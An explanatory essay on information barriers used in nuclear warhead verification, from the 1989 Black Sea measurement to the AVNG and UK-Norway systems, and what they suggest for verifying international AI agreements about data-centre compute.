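# Information barriers from nuclear warhead verification as a model for compliance-only AI monitoring

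## Pass-or-fail inspection and the parties it must protect

An information barrier is a measuring system that examines a secret object and gives an inspector only an agreed answer, usually pass or fail. The idea comes from nuclear arms control and dates from the 1980s. The United States and Russia have counted each other's warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues point out in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that under START and New START, two of the treaties limiting these weapons, inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A treaty that limited warheads themselves would need inspectors to confirm that a closed container does hold a warhead. Warhead designs are secret, so inspectors cannot open the container or see most of what a good detector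 would record from outside it. American, Russian, British and Norwegian scientists built information barriers to address this problem.

Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Several research groups have proposed agreements under which states would limit or declare the largest AI projects, and inspectors would need to know what the chips in a data centre are doing. The records that would show this also contain information inspectors should not see, so some proposals aim for monitoring that reports only whether the parties comply. How hard that is depends on who must not get the data. In the nuclear case, it was mainly the foreign inspector. A data centre is also within reach of its host government, and the nuclear designs never had to keep anything from the government hosting the inspection.

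### What a warhead's radiation gives away

Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays, and each isotope (a variant of an element with its own nuclear weight) emits them at its own set of energies. A germanium detector sorts gamma rays by energy finely enough to tell the isotopes apart, which is why radiation can identify a warhead through a closed lid. The trouble lies in how strong the signal is at each energy. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, write it as a product:

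C = S × M × G × F × ε × Ω

C is the count rate in one peak of the spectrum. S is the rate at which a gram of the isotope emits that gamma ray, which physicists can calculate from published data. The last two terms are the detector's efficiency and how much of the radiation it is placed to catch. M is the mass of the isotope, G is the fraction of gamma rays that escape the material itself, and F is the fraction that gets through everything around it. M, G and F depend on the weapon's design, including how much material it contains, the material's shape and the layers around it.

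Fetter and colleagues had real data for the formula. On 5 July 1989, near Yalta on the Black Sea, the Soviet Navy let a team from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, place a detector on a launch tube holding a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava*. The detector sat about 73 centimetres from the missile's centre and counted for about 24 minutes. It registered 393 gamma rays a second, against 36 on the adjacent empty tube, and the spectrum had clear peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The spectrum also showed traces of uranium-232, which forms only in reactors. The Soviet Union had evidently made this warhead's uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel, so the measurement revealed something about its weapons industry that nobody had set out to check.

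Fetter and colleagues fitted model warheads to the spectrum to see whether it exposed the design, but too many models fitted to identify it. The plutonium could weigh anything from 3 to 6 kilograms, and the high explosive around it could be 3 to 10 centimetres thick. They concluded that such readings cannot reveal sensitive design information, at least when taken from a few positions in under an hour. That is a fair reading of the fits, but the team could not make a model work in which a uranium shell directly surrounded the plutonium, so it had in effect ruled out one type of core. Cochran (1989), who had led the American delegation, wrote in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* that a series of readings several centimetres apart might have shown whether the weapon had two stages, and the distance between them. The Soviet design was therefore protected largely by the limit on where and how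 often the visitors could measure. Both publications suggested the same remedy, a detector that records only a few chosen energies, which is already close to an information barrier.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states may not help others to acquire nuclear weapons. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reports that some of these states, including Britain, take this to mean that an inspection must not reveal design information even to the inspector, so trusting inspectors to keep it secret is not enough. But restricting inspectors' access can make inspections less accurate. In an American field test in 1967, inspectors watched the dismantling of 72 supposed weapons, 32 of which were fakes. They judged fewer than half correctly with the least access and about 80 per cent with the most.

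### The agreed test

An information barrier is the hardware, software and procedures that separate the secret measurement from an open display. The two sides have to agree what "pass" means before anyone builds one. Yan and Glaser describe two ways of doing that in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

An attribute is an agreed property with a threshold, such as "more than 2 kilograms of plutonium". An attribute test needs no secret reference data, and the parties can try out the equipment on unclassified material. But the test cannot tell one type of warhead from another, and a cheat might assemble something that meets every threshold without being a weapon. The US-Russian plutonium systems of 1996 to 2009 mostly used attribute tests.

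A template is a stored measurement of a trusted reference item, which the system compares with every later item. Yan and Glaser report that templates are generally considered harder to cheat. But somebody has to establish that the reference item was genuine, and the stored measurement is itself a secret. A 1997 American study, summarised by Anderson and colleagues, suggested a way to handle both problems. The inspector would pick several supposedly identical items, a computer would check that their spectra matched without showing anyone the spectra, and the average would be kept in a store with two locks, one for each side.

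Even a one-word answer can leak. Reinhardt and colleagues state the ideal as

p(X | Y) = p(X)

where X is the secret and Y is the answer on the display: seeing the answer should leave the inspector's estimate of the secret exactly where it was. Taken strictly, this holds only if the answer is statistically unrelated to the secret, and few useful answers about a warhead are wholly unrelated to its design. To see how bad the leak could get, they simulated an object made of caesium-137 plus either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The choice of second isotope was the secret, worth at most one bit. The display showed only "valid" or "invalid". With a generous range of accepted readings, that answer could still give away nearly 0.8 of the bit.

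The size of the leak depends on what the inspector already believes. If the inspector has narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with yttrium or a fake with cobalt, a result of "valid" reveals the isotope. Reinhardt and colleagues propose scoring a barrier by its worst case over everything an inspector might already know. In their example, accepting a narrower range of readings reduced the leak to very little while still giving the inspector some information about whether the item was genuine. The worst case matters for AI because a government may know a good deal about the data centres on its territory before monitoring starts.

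### Two kinds of trust

Nobody will rely on such a device without checking it, and the two sides want to check for different things. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, defines them briefly. Certification is the process by which the inspected party gains confidence that its sensitive information stays secure. Authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the object. (Nuclear papers call the inspected party the "host"; some AI papers call it the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".)

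Satisfying either party alone is fairly easy. If the inspected party builds the box, it can be sure that nothing leaks, but the inspector can't be sure that the box won't show "pass" for an empty container. If the inspector builds it, the inspected party has to worry about a hidden channel that carries the secret out. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) reduces the conflict to possession, since each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment before use and only one can be. The paper also notes that the inspected party demands total confidence while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence, although either can veto the design.

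Their solution starts with a joint design. The inspected party certifies several identical copies, and the inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes another home to take apart. This works only if nobody can tamper with any copy in the meantime, and MacArthur and colleagues concede that the process can be cumbersome and expensive.

Besides using equipment, inspectors have to enter the building. Managed access, meaning planned and restricted entry to a sensitive site, limits what they see on the way.

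### What AI monitoring would check

A rule for AI might look like the reference case published in 2026 by War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size would be forbidden. (Training produces a model by adjusting it over enormous amounts of data.) Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a stricter arrangement, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research.

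Both rules are about computation because it is easier to verify than whether a model is dangerous. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) judges that present techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party. Chips are easier to check because large training runs need great numbers of them in buildings that are hard to hide, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Inspectors could check how many chips a site has, where they are, how much power they draw and what workloads they run. A workload is one job, such as a training run or the answer to a user's request. The board also lists checks on training data, on whether developers followed a declared safety protocol, and on whether anyone is using a model in a particular field such as the military.

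Much of this seems feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware. It is harder to ensure completeness, meaning that nothing relevant was left out of what was declared or monitored. Cochran admitted in 1989 that a navy could evade shipboard detectors by keeping its warheads on land until a crisis. The UN board points out that an AI developer can do much the same by renting chips in another country.

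### What the records would expose, and to whom

An inspector could settle what a workload was most directly by reading its records: the code, the input data and the results. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in the newsletter amodo, lists what a scheme should withhold: model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and details of unrelated infrastructure. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they account for most of its value. Anyone with enough chips can run a copy of them, whereas a state that obtained a warhead's gamma spectrum would have clues to the design but would still have to build the weapon. The code and data contain trade secrets about how the developer trained the model. Once a model is in service, the records also contain what people typed into it, which may include medical questions, legal drafts or criticism of a government.

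These secrets belong to different people, and this is the largest departure from the nuclear case.

| Party | In a warhead inspection | In AI monitoring | What it could lose in AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | A foreign state or international agency | The same | Confidence in a false "pass" |
| Inspected party | The state that owns the warhead | The operator, the company or agency that runs the data centre | Weights, trade secrets |
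| Users | None | People and firms whose work runs on the chips | Conversations, files, their own models |
| Host government | The same as the inspected party | Separate from the operator, usually with legal power over it | Strategic facts, such as the country's total computing capacity |

A state that owns a warhead already knows its design, so raw measurements that stay on its side of the barrier do no harm. The designers also considered outsiders, chiefly countries that might want to build a bomb, but Fetter and colleagues expected ordinary confidentiality to keep the information from them. In a data centre, however, the host government may be able to order the operator to hand over raw records that stay on the inspected side. A barrier could therefore keep every secret from the foreign inspector without protecting users from the host government.

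Some proposals give the host government a formal role. In one reporting scheme that the UN board describes, developers would notify either their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. Reporting the size of a training run this way may be unobjectionable, since in a treaty between states the host government would often be the party that signed and has to answer for violations. Sending users' conversations through the same channel would be much harder to justify. Certification would also be harder. A warhead barrier has to satisfy one owner of secrets, who has laboratories to examine it. The users of a data centre have no laboratory and no part in the negotiations, and the government that might speak for them may be the party they need protection from.

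### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

No agreement yet existed for such an inspection to verify. In September 2026 the two countries' regular trade consultations included AI for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

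In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

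Researchers were ahead of the diplomats on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. It divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary.

The techniques discussed elsewhere fit these headings fairly well. Audits, inspections and whistleblower protection are forms of oversight. Proof draws on cryptography. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a record without showing it, so an inspector can detect later changes. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Infrastructure means the chips and the buildings. Some recent chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected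 area whose contents are shielded from the machine's operator, and can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software they have loaded. The UN board doubts that this protection would hold against every state-level attacker. Shih and colleagues say only that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The estimates the board collected for hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

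## The US-Russian plutonium measurement systems, 1996 to 2009

Rival states have built measuring equipment together before. In 1996 Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, began a joint study called the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had plutonium left over from dismantled weapons, and they wanted a way for the IAEA to confirm that it stayed out of new ones. They could already offer material for inspection voluntarily, as the United States had done in 1993 with two tonnes of plutonium and ten of highly enriched uranium, but it could withdraw that material at any time. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the new arrangement would be permanent and would also cover material with secret properties. Converting all of that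 material to unclassified forms before inspection could have taken decades.

The parties considered four levels of ambition, ranging from the IAEA accepting only unclassified material to the IAEA following warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. They chose the second-lowest level, at which the IAEA would accept classified forms of plutonium and uranium without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts. Going further would have required trusted templates of particular warheads and raised much greater security concerns. To decide how many containers to check, the working group assumed that a country might gain a strategic advantage by secretly taking back about 1 per cent of the monitored stock.

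The group first looked for a detector that could not pick up anything secret, but found none that was adequate. It then agreed to put good detectors behind an information barrier and to test for attributes. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists the three attributes the parties chose. The container had to hold plutonium. The plutonium had to contain less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which is true of weapon plutonium in both countries. Its mass had to exceed a threshold, which the parties had still not fixed in 2001 and expected to set separately for each stock. The parties worked out the method only for plutonium, although the initiative was also meant to cover uranium.

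### From the container to the lamps

American and Russian specialists together specified the measuring system, which they called AVNG, for attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays. The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF eventually built one at Sarov. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues describe a machine that fills a shielded room in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*. A hydraulic loader moves a sealed storage container into a cavity about half a metre wide. The cavity is surrounded by 164 tubes of helium-3 gas, each a metre long, set in polyethylene. The plastic slows neutrons from the plutonium enough for the helium to capture them, and each capture produces an electrical pulse. A germanium detector records the gamma rays.

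The gamma rays show whether plutonium is present and in what ratio its isotopes occur. They can't give the mass directly, because a lump of plutonium absorbs most of the gamma rays from its own interior. Neutrons escape more easily. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and throw out several neutrons at once, so the electronics count how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. From those three counts a computer can solve for three unknowns: the mass of plutonium-240, the share of neutrons that come from other reactions, and how far neutrons set off further fissions in the material. The total mass is then

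M = m / f

where m is the mass of plutonium-240 and f is the fraction of the plutonium that consists of it, which the gamma rays supply. (Strictly, m is an "effective" mass, because rarer isotopes also contribute some neutrons.) The calculation needs both detectors, so if they took turns, one secret result would have to wait in memory for the other. The specification therefore preferred them to measure at the same time.

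Shielded cables carry the pulses to an electronics cabinet, which is also shielded so that radio signals can't carry data out or instructions in. Two analysers in the cabinet calculate the isotopic ratio and the neutron results, and a further stage compares these figures with the thresholds and produces a yes or no for each attribute. A data barrier, which lets signals travel only in the permitted direction, passes the answers to red and green lamps on a panel. The operator's only inputs are simple switches that start a measurement. The switches work only in a fixed order, so nobody can measure an item until the machine has calibrated itself on known sources and recorded the background radiation.

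*Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, 1999) describes in detail the data barrier in a closely related American system that Russian visitors saw in 2000. Optical fibres ran from transmitters in the cabinet to receivers at the display, so nothing could come back along them. Each test result also passed through a flip-flop, a simple circuit that holds one of two states and here could change only once per measurement. This limited the six result lamps to at most six bits in total, whereas a lamp free to blink could have sent out a secret number bit by bit. MacArthur admits that a separate security device would ideally have timed the flip-flops. The computer that produced the results timed them instead, so the limit on blinking depended partly on a computer inside the barrier.

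The specification also called for as little software as possible, to make the system easier to check. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes how the designs changed. In a first American prototype, shown to the other parties in June 1999, the neutron analyser was a desktop computer running Windows and the IAEA's standard program. By 2000, every computer ran from a read-only chip that held about as much data as a floppy disk. A later American system went back to commercial products, including a version of Windows XP, as an experiment. White concludes that this made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

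### Two modes, and a watchdog on the power supply

MacArthur, Langner and colleagues concede in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that red and green lamps alone give an inspector little reason to trust the result. The designers therefore gave the system two modes. In secure mode, the default, the lamps are the only output. In open mode, the inspector can see the gamma spectrum, the neutron counts and the calculated values on a monitor. Open mode works only with unclassified items, which come in specially marked containers that sensors inside the machine recognise. In the Russian version, the mark is a pair of grooves.

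An inspector who watches the machine measure a known item correctly in open mode can infer that it will also measure a secret item correctly, but only if the machine behaves the same way in both modes. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains that AVNG has a control computer for the doors and container sensors and a separate measurement computer for the radiation data. Messages can pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer, so the measurement computer gets no signal about whether the item is secret. A hidden switch could still change the machine's behavior in response to something else, such as the radiation itself.

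The systems kept all secret data in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The programs were on chips that nobody could rewrite, and there were no disks. Cutting the power was therefore enough to erase the secret data, and the designers used a device called the security watchdog to do this.

*Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000) describes the watchdog in the American system. It had no software and consisted mainly of two relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets. All power for the rest of the system passed through one or the other. Opening any door opened the main relay, which shut off the computers and cleared their memory. About 20 seconds later the other relay could restore the power, but only if two push-buttons in the detector showed that it held one of the marked containers.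 An ordinary container pressed both buttons, an empty detector pressed neither, and a marked container pressed only the one that allowed the power to return. Removing the marked container while a door was open cut the power again.

When the doors closed, a capacitor kept the computers running while one relay took over from the other. A restart would have required recalibrating the whole system and made any checks an inspector had done with the doors open worthless.

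Both relays needed an electric current to stay closed, so a loose wire or a dead power supply would shut the system down rather than leave it running with a door open. Each cabinet door had two switches, and either could cut the power. Volatile memory might keep some trace of its contents, so staff could also press an emergency button and let the computers restart before opening the door. The restart overwrote the whole memory, and staff could repeat it as often as they liked.

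The extra wipe depended on people following a procedure. *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) ranks that kind of protection last, because people make mistakes, especially over many years. Its requirements for the American system also forbid archiving secret data. The parties could keep a record of the unclassified answers with each container's number, in a form that both could read and neither could alter. Many AI proposals depend on stored records, but this system left no raw measurements that anyone could demand later.

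### Six tests and an invented item

The system for Russian visitors originated with a storage site at Mayak, Russia, which the United States was helping to build. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the site would hold up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium, and the US Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. Russia treated the plutonium's isotopic composition and mass as secret. American laboratories therefore set out to show Russian officials, using a part from an American weapon, that an information barrier could protect such secrets. The project was separate from the Trilateral Initiative, although many of the same specialists worked on both.

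The system tested six attributes, including AVNG's three. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compares the approach to calling something a duck if it looks, walks and quacks like one. A good attribute separates the items a treaty covers from other items. The two sides must also be able to discuss it, which is difficult if the property's existence is secret. Some attributes proved impractical. The designers had hoped to test for gallium, which manufacturers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it, but their detectors found no clear sign of it even in pieces known to contain it.

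To illustrate the tests with a hypothetical example, suppose a container holds a compact piece of plutonium metal that a factory chemically purified in the summer of 1985, and the measurement takes place in August 2000.

| Test | Condition for a green lamp | Reading for the invented item | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma peaks stand out by at least five sigma | 15 sigma for the weakest peak | Green |
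| Isotopic ratio | Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1 | 0.064 | Green |
| Mass | More than 500 grams | 1,200 grams | Green |
| Age | Older than 1 January 1997 | About 15 years old | Green |
| Absence of oxide | The two signs of oxide do not both appear | One sign appears | Green |
| Symmetry | No bank of neutron detectors differs from the average by more than 15% | Largest difference 9% | Green |

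Sigma is the expected size of random scatter in a count. Suppose the detector records 2,600 gamma rays around the weakest peak, and the background estimated from counts at neighbouring energies is 1,600. The excess is 1,000, with an uncertainty of about √(2,600 + 1,600), or 65, so the peak is about 15 sigma above the background.

Metal that is 6.0 per cent plutonium-240 and 93.5 per cent plutonium-239 has an isotopic ratio of 0.064. Johnson warns that the limited counting time could throw the measured ratio off by perhaps 10 per cent, but a reading between 0.058 and 0.071 still passes comfortably. The threshold was set for political reasons. Russia treats its own definition of weapon-grade plutonium as sensitive, so the Americans picked a round figure that referred to neither country's definition. It happened to be well away from both American weapon plutonium and reactor-grade plutonium,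 which has a ratio of about 0.25. A threshold closer to either would have led to more mistakes.

The mass test uses the formula given earlier. If the neutron counter finds 72 grams of plutonium-240, the total is 72 / 0.060 = 1,200 grams. The threshold of 500 grams comes from a fact that the United States had already made public, namely that every American pit containing plutonium contains at least that much. (A pit is the core of a nuclear weapon's first stage.)

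The age test uses americium-241, which builds up as plutonium-241 decays. If the factory removed all the americium in 1985, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is roughly

2^(t/14.3) − 1

where t is the time in years since then and 14.3 years is the half-life of plutonium-241. After 15 years the ratio is about 1.07. Plutonium purified on 1 January 1997 would have reached only about 0.19 by August 2000, so the invented item is clearly old enough. The date comes from an agreement under which Russia and the United States set aside all plutonium they had produced since the beginning of 1997, so newer plutonium should not be in a weapon. The clock starts at the last purification, however, and old weapon plutonium that somebody had purified again in 1998 would fail.

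No radiation measurement can prove directly that plutonium of unknown shape is metal, so the fifth test looks for oxide instead. In oxide, alpha particles from the plutonium strike oxygen and release extra neutrons. The first sign of oxide is that alpha, the ratio of these extra neutrons to those from spontaneous fission, exceeds 0.5. The second is a gamma peak at an energy of 871 kiloelectronvolts. Johnson explains that either sign can mislead, since other light elements also release extra neutrons and nitrogen can produce the same gamma peak. The test therefore gives a red lamp only if both appear. If an impurity raises a metal item's alpha to 0.6 but there is no peak, the lamp is correctly green. However, oxide with a faint peak would also get a green lamp. In the demonstration the peak had to reach three sigma to count, although Johnson's paper, from the month before, gives five sigma.

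The neutron counter measures symmetry with eight banks of tubes around the item. If the banks record 10,900, 9,300, 10,200, 9,900, 10,100, 9,800, 10,000 and 9,800 neutrons, the average is 10,000 and the largest difference from it is 9 per cent.

Six green lamps show that the item weighs more than 500 grams, but not whether it weighs 600 or 6,000. A ball cast from spare weapon-grade metal could produce the same result. The symmetry test is the only one that checks the item's form, and AVNG did not include it.

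### The demonstration at Los Alamos

The Russian delegation visited Los Alamos National Laboratory from 14 to 17 August 2000 and watched the demonstration on the 16th. American staff started the system after the first visitors arrived, then recorded the background and calibrated the detectors. In open mode they measured two unclassified items. One was a lopsided array of plutonium plates with a high proportion of plutonium-240, which should fail the isotopic and symmetry tests. The other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. These measurements let the visitors check that the system lit its red lamps when it should.

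The staff next switched to secure mode and measured a real pit, and the lamps showed that it had the declared characteristics. To show that the lamps gave the same results in both modes, the staff then let the Russians choose one of the unclassified items to measure again in secure mode. The Russians chose the oxide. Finally, the staff showed that an attempt to get through the barrier shut the system down. Once it was off, the visitors could come closer and question the engineers. The system needed about an hour to determine all six attributes.

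The demonstration is better evidence that such a system can be certified than that it can be authenticated. The United States was willing to let a detector measure one of its own weapon parts with foreign officials present, and White reports that it had certified the system for that site. The Russians could compare open and secure results for one item, but they had no independent way to confirm that a pit was in the machine or that the computers processed it in the same way as the other items. The Americans documented the system as though Russia were going to authenticate it. *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* describes it as a prototype for demonstration only and adds that further work would have to include components that each government could trust enough to certify.

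### Faults that appeared only in secure mode

Langner, Hsue and colleagues reported that some faults in the two American prototypes occurred intermittently in secure mode and never in open mode. The diagnostic displays worked only in open mode, so the engineers could not use them to trace these faults and spent a great deal of time looking for the causes. Ordinary IAEA instruments have screens that show an inspector what has gone wrong. The specification had removed them because every extra output could leak information, and in secure mode the machine could report only whether it was working.

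As a remedy, Langner and colleagues suggest a private display on which the inspected party could read error codes. A data barrier would assure the inspector that nobody was using the connection to tamper with the machine. The display would not compromise secrecy, since the inspected state already knows what is in the container, but one side would see messages the other couldn't. A machine in regular use would also have to run much longer than one in a demonstration. Engineers calculated that the later American system built from commercial parts had an 82.5 per cent chance of working for ten years without a replacement component. If many such machines were in use, some would almost certainly need repairs, and the American requirements allowed repairs only when both parties were present.

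Calibration was also difficult because the stock was secret. Inspectors normally test an instrument on reference items that resemble what they will measure, and the best source of these is the stock itself. Here they could not measure a weapon part independently and then use it as a standard, so they had to test the instruments on unclassified plutonium that might be quite unlike the real items. Storage containers added to the difficulty, because heavy shielding can greatly weaken and change the radiation that reaches the detectors. Whiteson and MacArthur considered a blind test, in which the inspector would bring an item whose contents the inspected party did not know. They concluded that it might be impossible, since a state has to keep track of all plutonium on its territory.

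To get around this, the specialists wanted to make more use of computer simulation. American laboratories also worked on a device that imitates a detector's electrical pulses, so that an inspector could test the electronics without relying on plutonium from the inspected party. Langner, Landry and colleagues (2001) report in *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* that the neutron version existed but could not yet produce pulses fast enough to imitate a large plutonium source. Such a device would also test only the electronics, not the detector.

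### The end of the initiative and the test at Sarov

By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. Shea blames the failure mainly on politics. A separate plutonium agreement between the two countries had drawn attention away in 2000. George W. Bush's administration then declined to support an international disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. In September 2002 the parties closed the initiative and declared it a success. That left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014).

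In its final report, the working group said it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, which seems generous. Mayhew, in *Verification Is Possible*, lists authentication among the questions still open in 2002, along with the cost and the point at which plutonium would count as permanently unusable for weapons. If the IAEA supplied a machine, the inspected state would examine it by undisclosed methods and might never give it back. The three parties had agreed to design, build and test the equipment jointly, but they had not completed a machine that all of them accepted. Mayhew thinks they could probably have settled these matters with more time. Shea himself still named authentication as unresolved at a seminar in 2014.

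The laboratories continued without the IAEA. VNIIEF built AVNG with American funding under a separate US-Russian agreement, and the Russians demonstrated it at Sarov over three days in June 2009. They had set the mass threshold at 2 kilograms, so the hypothetical item above would have passed the American test and failed this one. According to *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, the machine stood in a secure area that the American observers could not enter. The observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, where they followed the measurements by telephone each morning and watched a video of them in the afternoon.

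The observers had several ways to check that the video was genuine. Each morning they handed over an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium source came next, and once had the operators run a calibration on an empty container. The calibration failed, as expected.

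VNIIEF had four plutonium sources made for the measurements, and a second Russian institute had tested them and sealed them in their containers. On the first day, a 3.5-kilogram source with an isotopic ratio of 0.07 produced three green lamps. Other measurements used 1-kilogram sources with ratios of 0.07 and 0.25, and a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Kondratov and colleagues report that the lamps were correct every time. Their day-by-day account does not include a measurement of the fourth source, which would have been the hardest to judge because its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were exactly at the two thresholds.

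No secret item went into AVNG. On the last day, the operators took the 1-kilogram source with the ratio of 0.25, which they had just measured in open mode, and filled in the groove that marked its container as unclassified. AVNG then treated the source as secret, and they measured it again with the doors shut and the monitor disconnected. They also opened a door in secure mode, pressed the emergency button and switched off the main circuit breaker, and each action shut down the computers and cut the power. AVNG worked as designed on unclassified plutonium, and White reports that Russia had certified it for use at the site. The evidence that a government would use such a machine on a real weapon part still comes from Los Alamos in 2000.

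Luke (2010), a member of the American side, concludes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design such a system together, though it takes a great deal of work. The specialists met twice a year at first and spoke by telephone every month, but Luke still thinks they should have communicated more. The project took far too long, and people kept leaving. Both sides had agreed from the start on three attributes and on the need to protect them, which helped. Luke considers general research into "advanced information barriers" a waste of resources, because designers need to know what a particular agreement will measure and what harm a leak would do.

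AVNG never had such an agreement to operate under. No inspection regime adopted it or the American prototypes. The Trilateral Initiative had designed AVNG for the IAEA, which would still have had to authenticate it before using it.

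## The UK-Norway information barrier and inspection exercises

Both countries that developed AVNG already knew how to make nuclear weapons. In 2007 Britain began similar work with Norway, which has none and has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. No nuclear-weapon state had tried to develop verification methods with a country without nuclear weapons before.

Britain's interest dated from a 1998 defence review, in which the government expected future international negotiations to include British warheads. The Ministry of Defence then told its weapons laboratory, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), to study verification, according to the *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control*, from the US nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017). For Norway, the issue was whether it had to take the nuclear-weapon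 states' disarmament on trust. Høibråten (2011), the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment, asked in the talk *NWS and NNWS* whether all other states should do so, and whether they had a choice. Article VI of the treaty obliges every party, with or without nuclear weapons, to pursue disarmament, so Norway could regard the work as part of its own duty.

The same treaty bars Britain from giving away weapon design information and Norwegian inspectors from acquiring it. Britain could not have waived this rule however much it trusted Norway, because the rule also protects other countries that would be less safe if weapon designs spread. Users of a data centre would need similar protection, which the operator and the inspector could not agree to waive.

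*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the precautions. In the first exercises the partners swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-weapon state, so the inspected side had no real secrets to reveal. The exercises took place in Norway, at an imaginary weapons plant that the planners based on features any such plant might have. The mock weapon contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that has no use as a nuclear explosive.

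### A barrier that runs on batteries

The British and Norwegian barrier is portable, runs on batteries and initially ran only one test, whereas AVNG filled a shielded room and tested three attributes. AWE built one prototype and two Norwegian institutes built another from the same design. Each has a germanium detector connected to an electronic unit made of ordinary commercial components. The unit records the energies of the gamma rays, compares them with those expected from the declared material, shows a green or red light, and immediately deletes the measurement.

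The unit is modular, which makes it easier to authenticate. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the inspected party to replace any module and can then examine the one removed. After the measurement, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the data, because it may still hold traces of the secret. That module is also where a cheat would most want to hide something. The partners also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions a processor carries out. They wanted to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

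The first prototypes tested only for cobalt-60. A follow-up paper, Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), describes how the partners then adapted the barrier to plutonium. The newer version confirms that plutonium is present and tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed threshold, but it does not test mass. The isotopic test is the same as AVNG's with the ratio inverted, so weapon plutonium must score above the threshold rather than below it.

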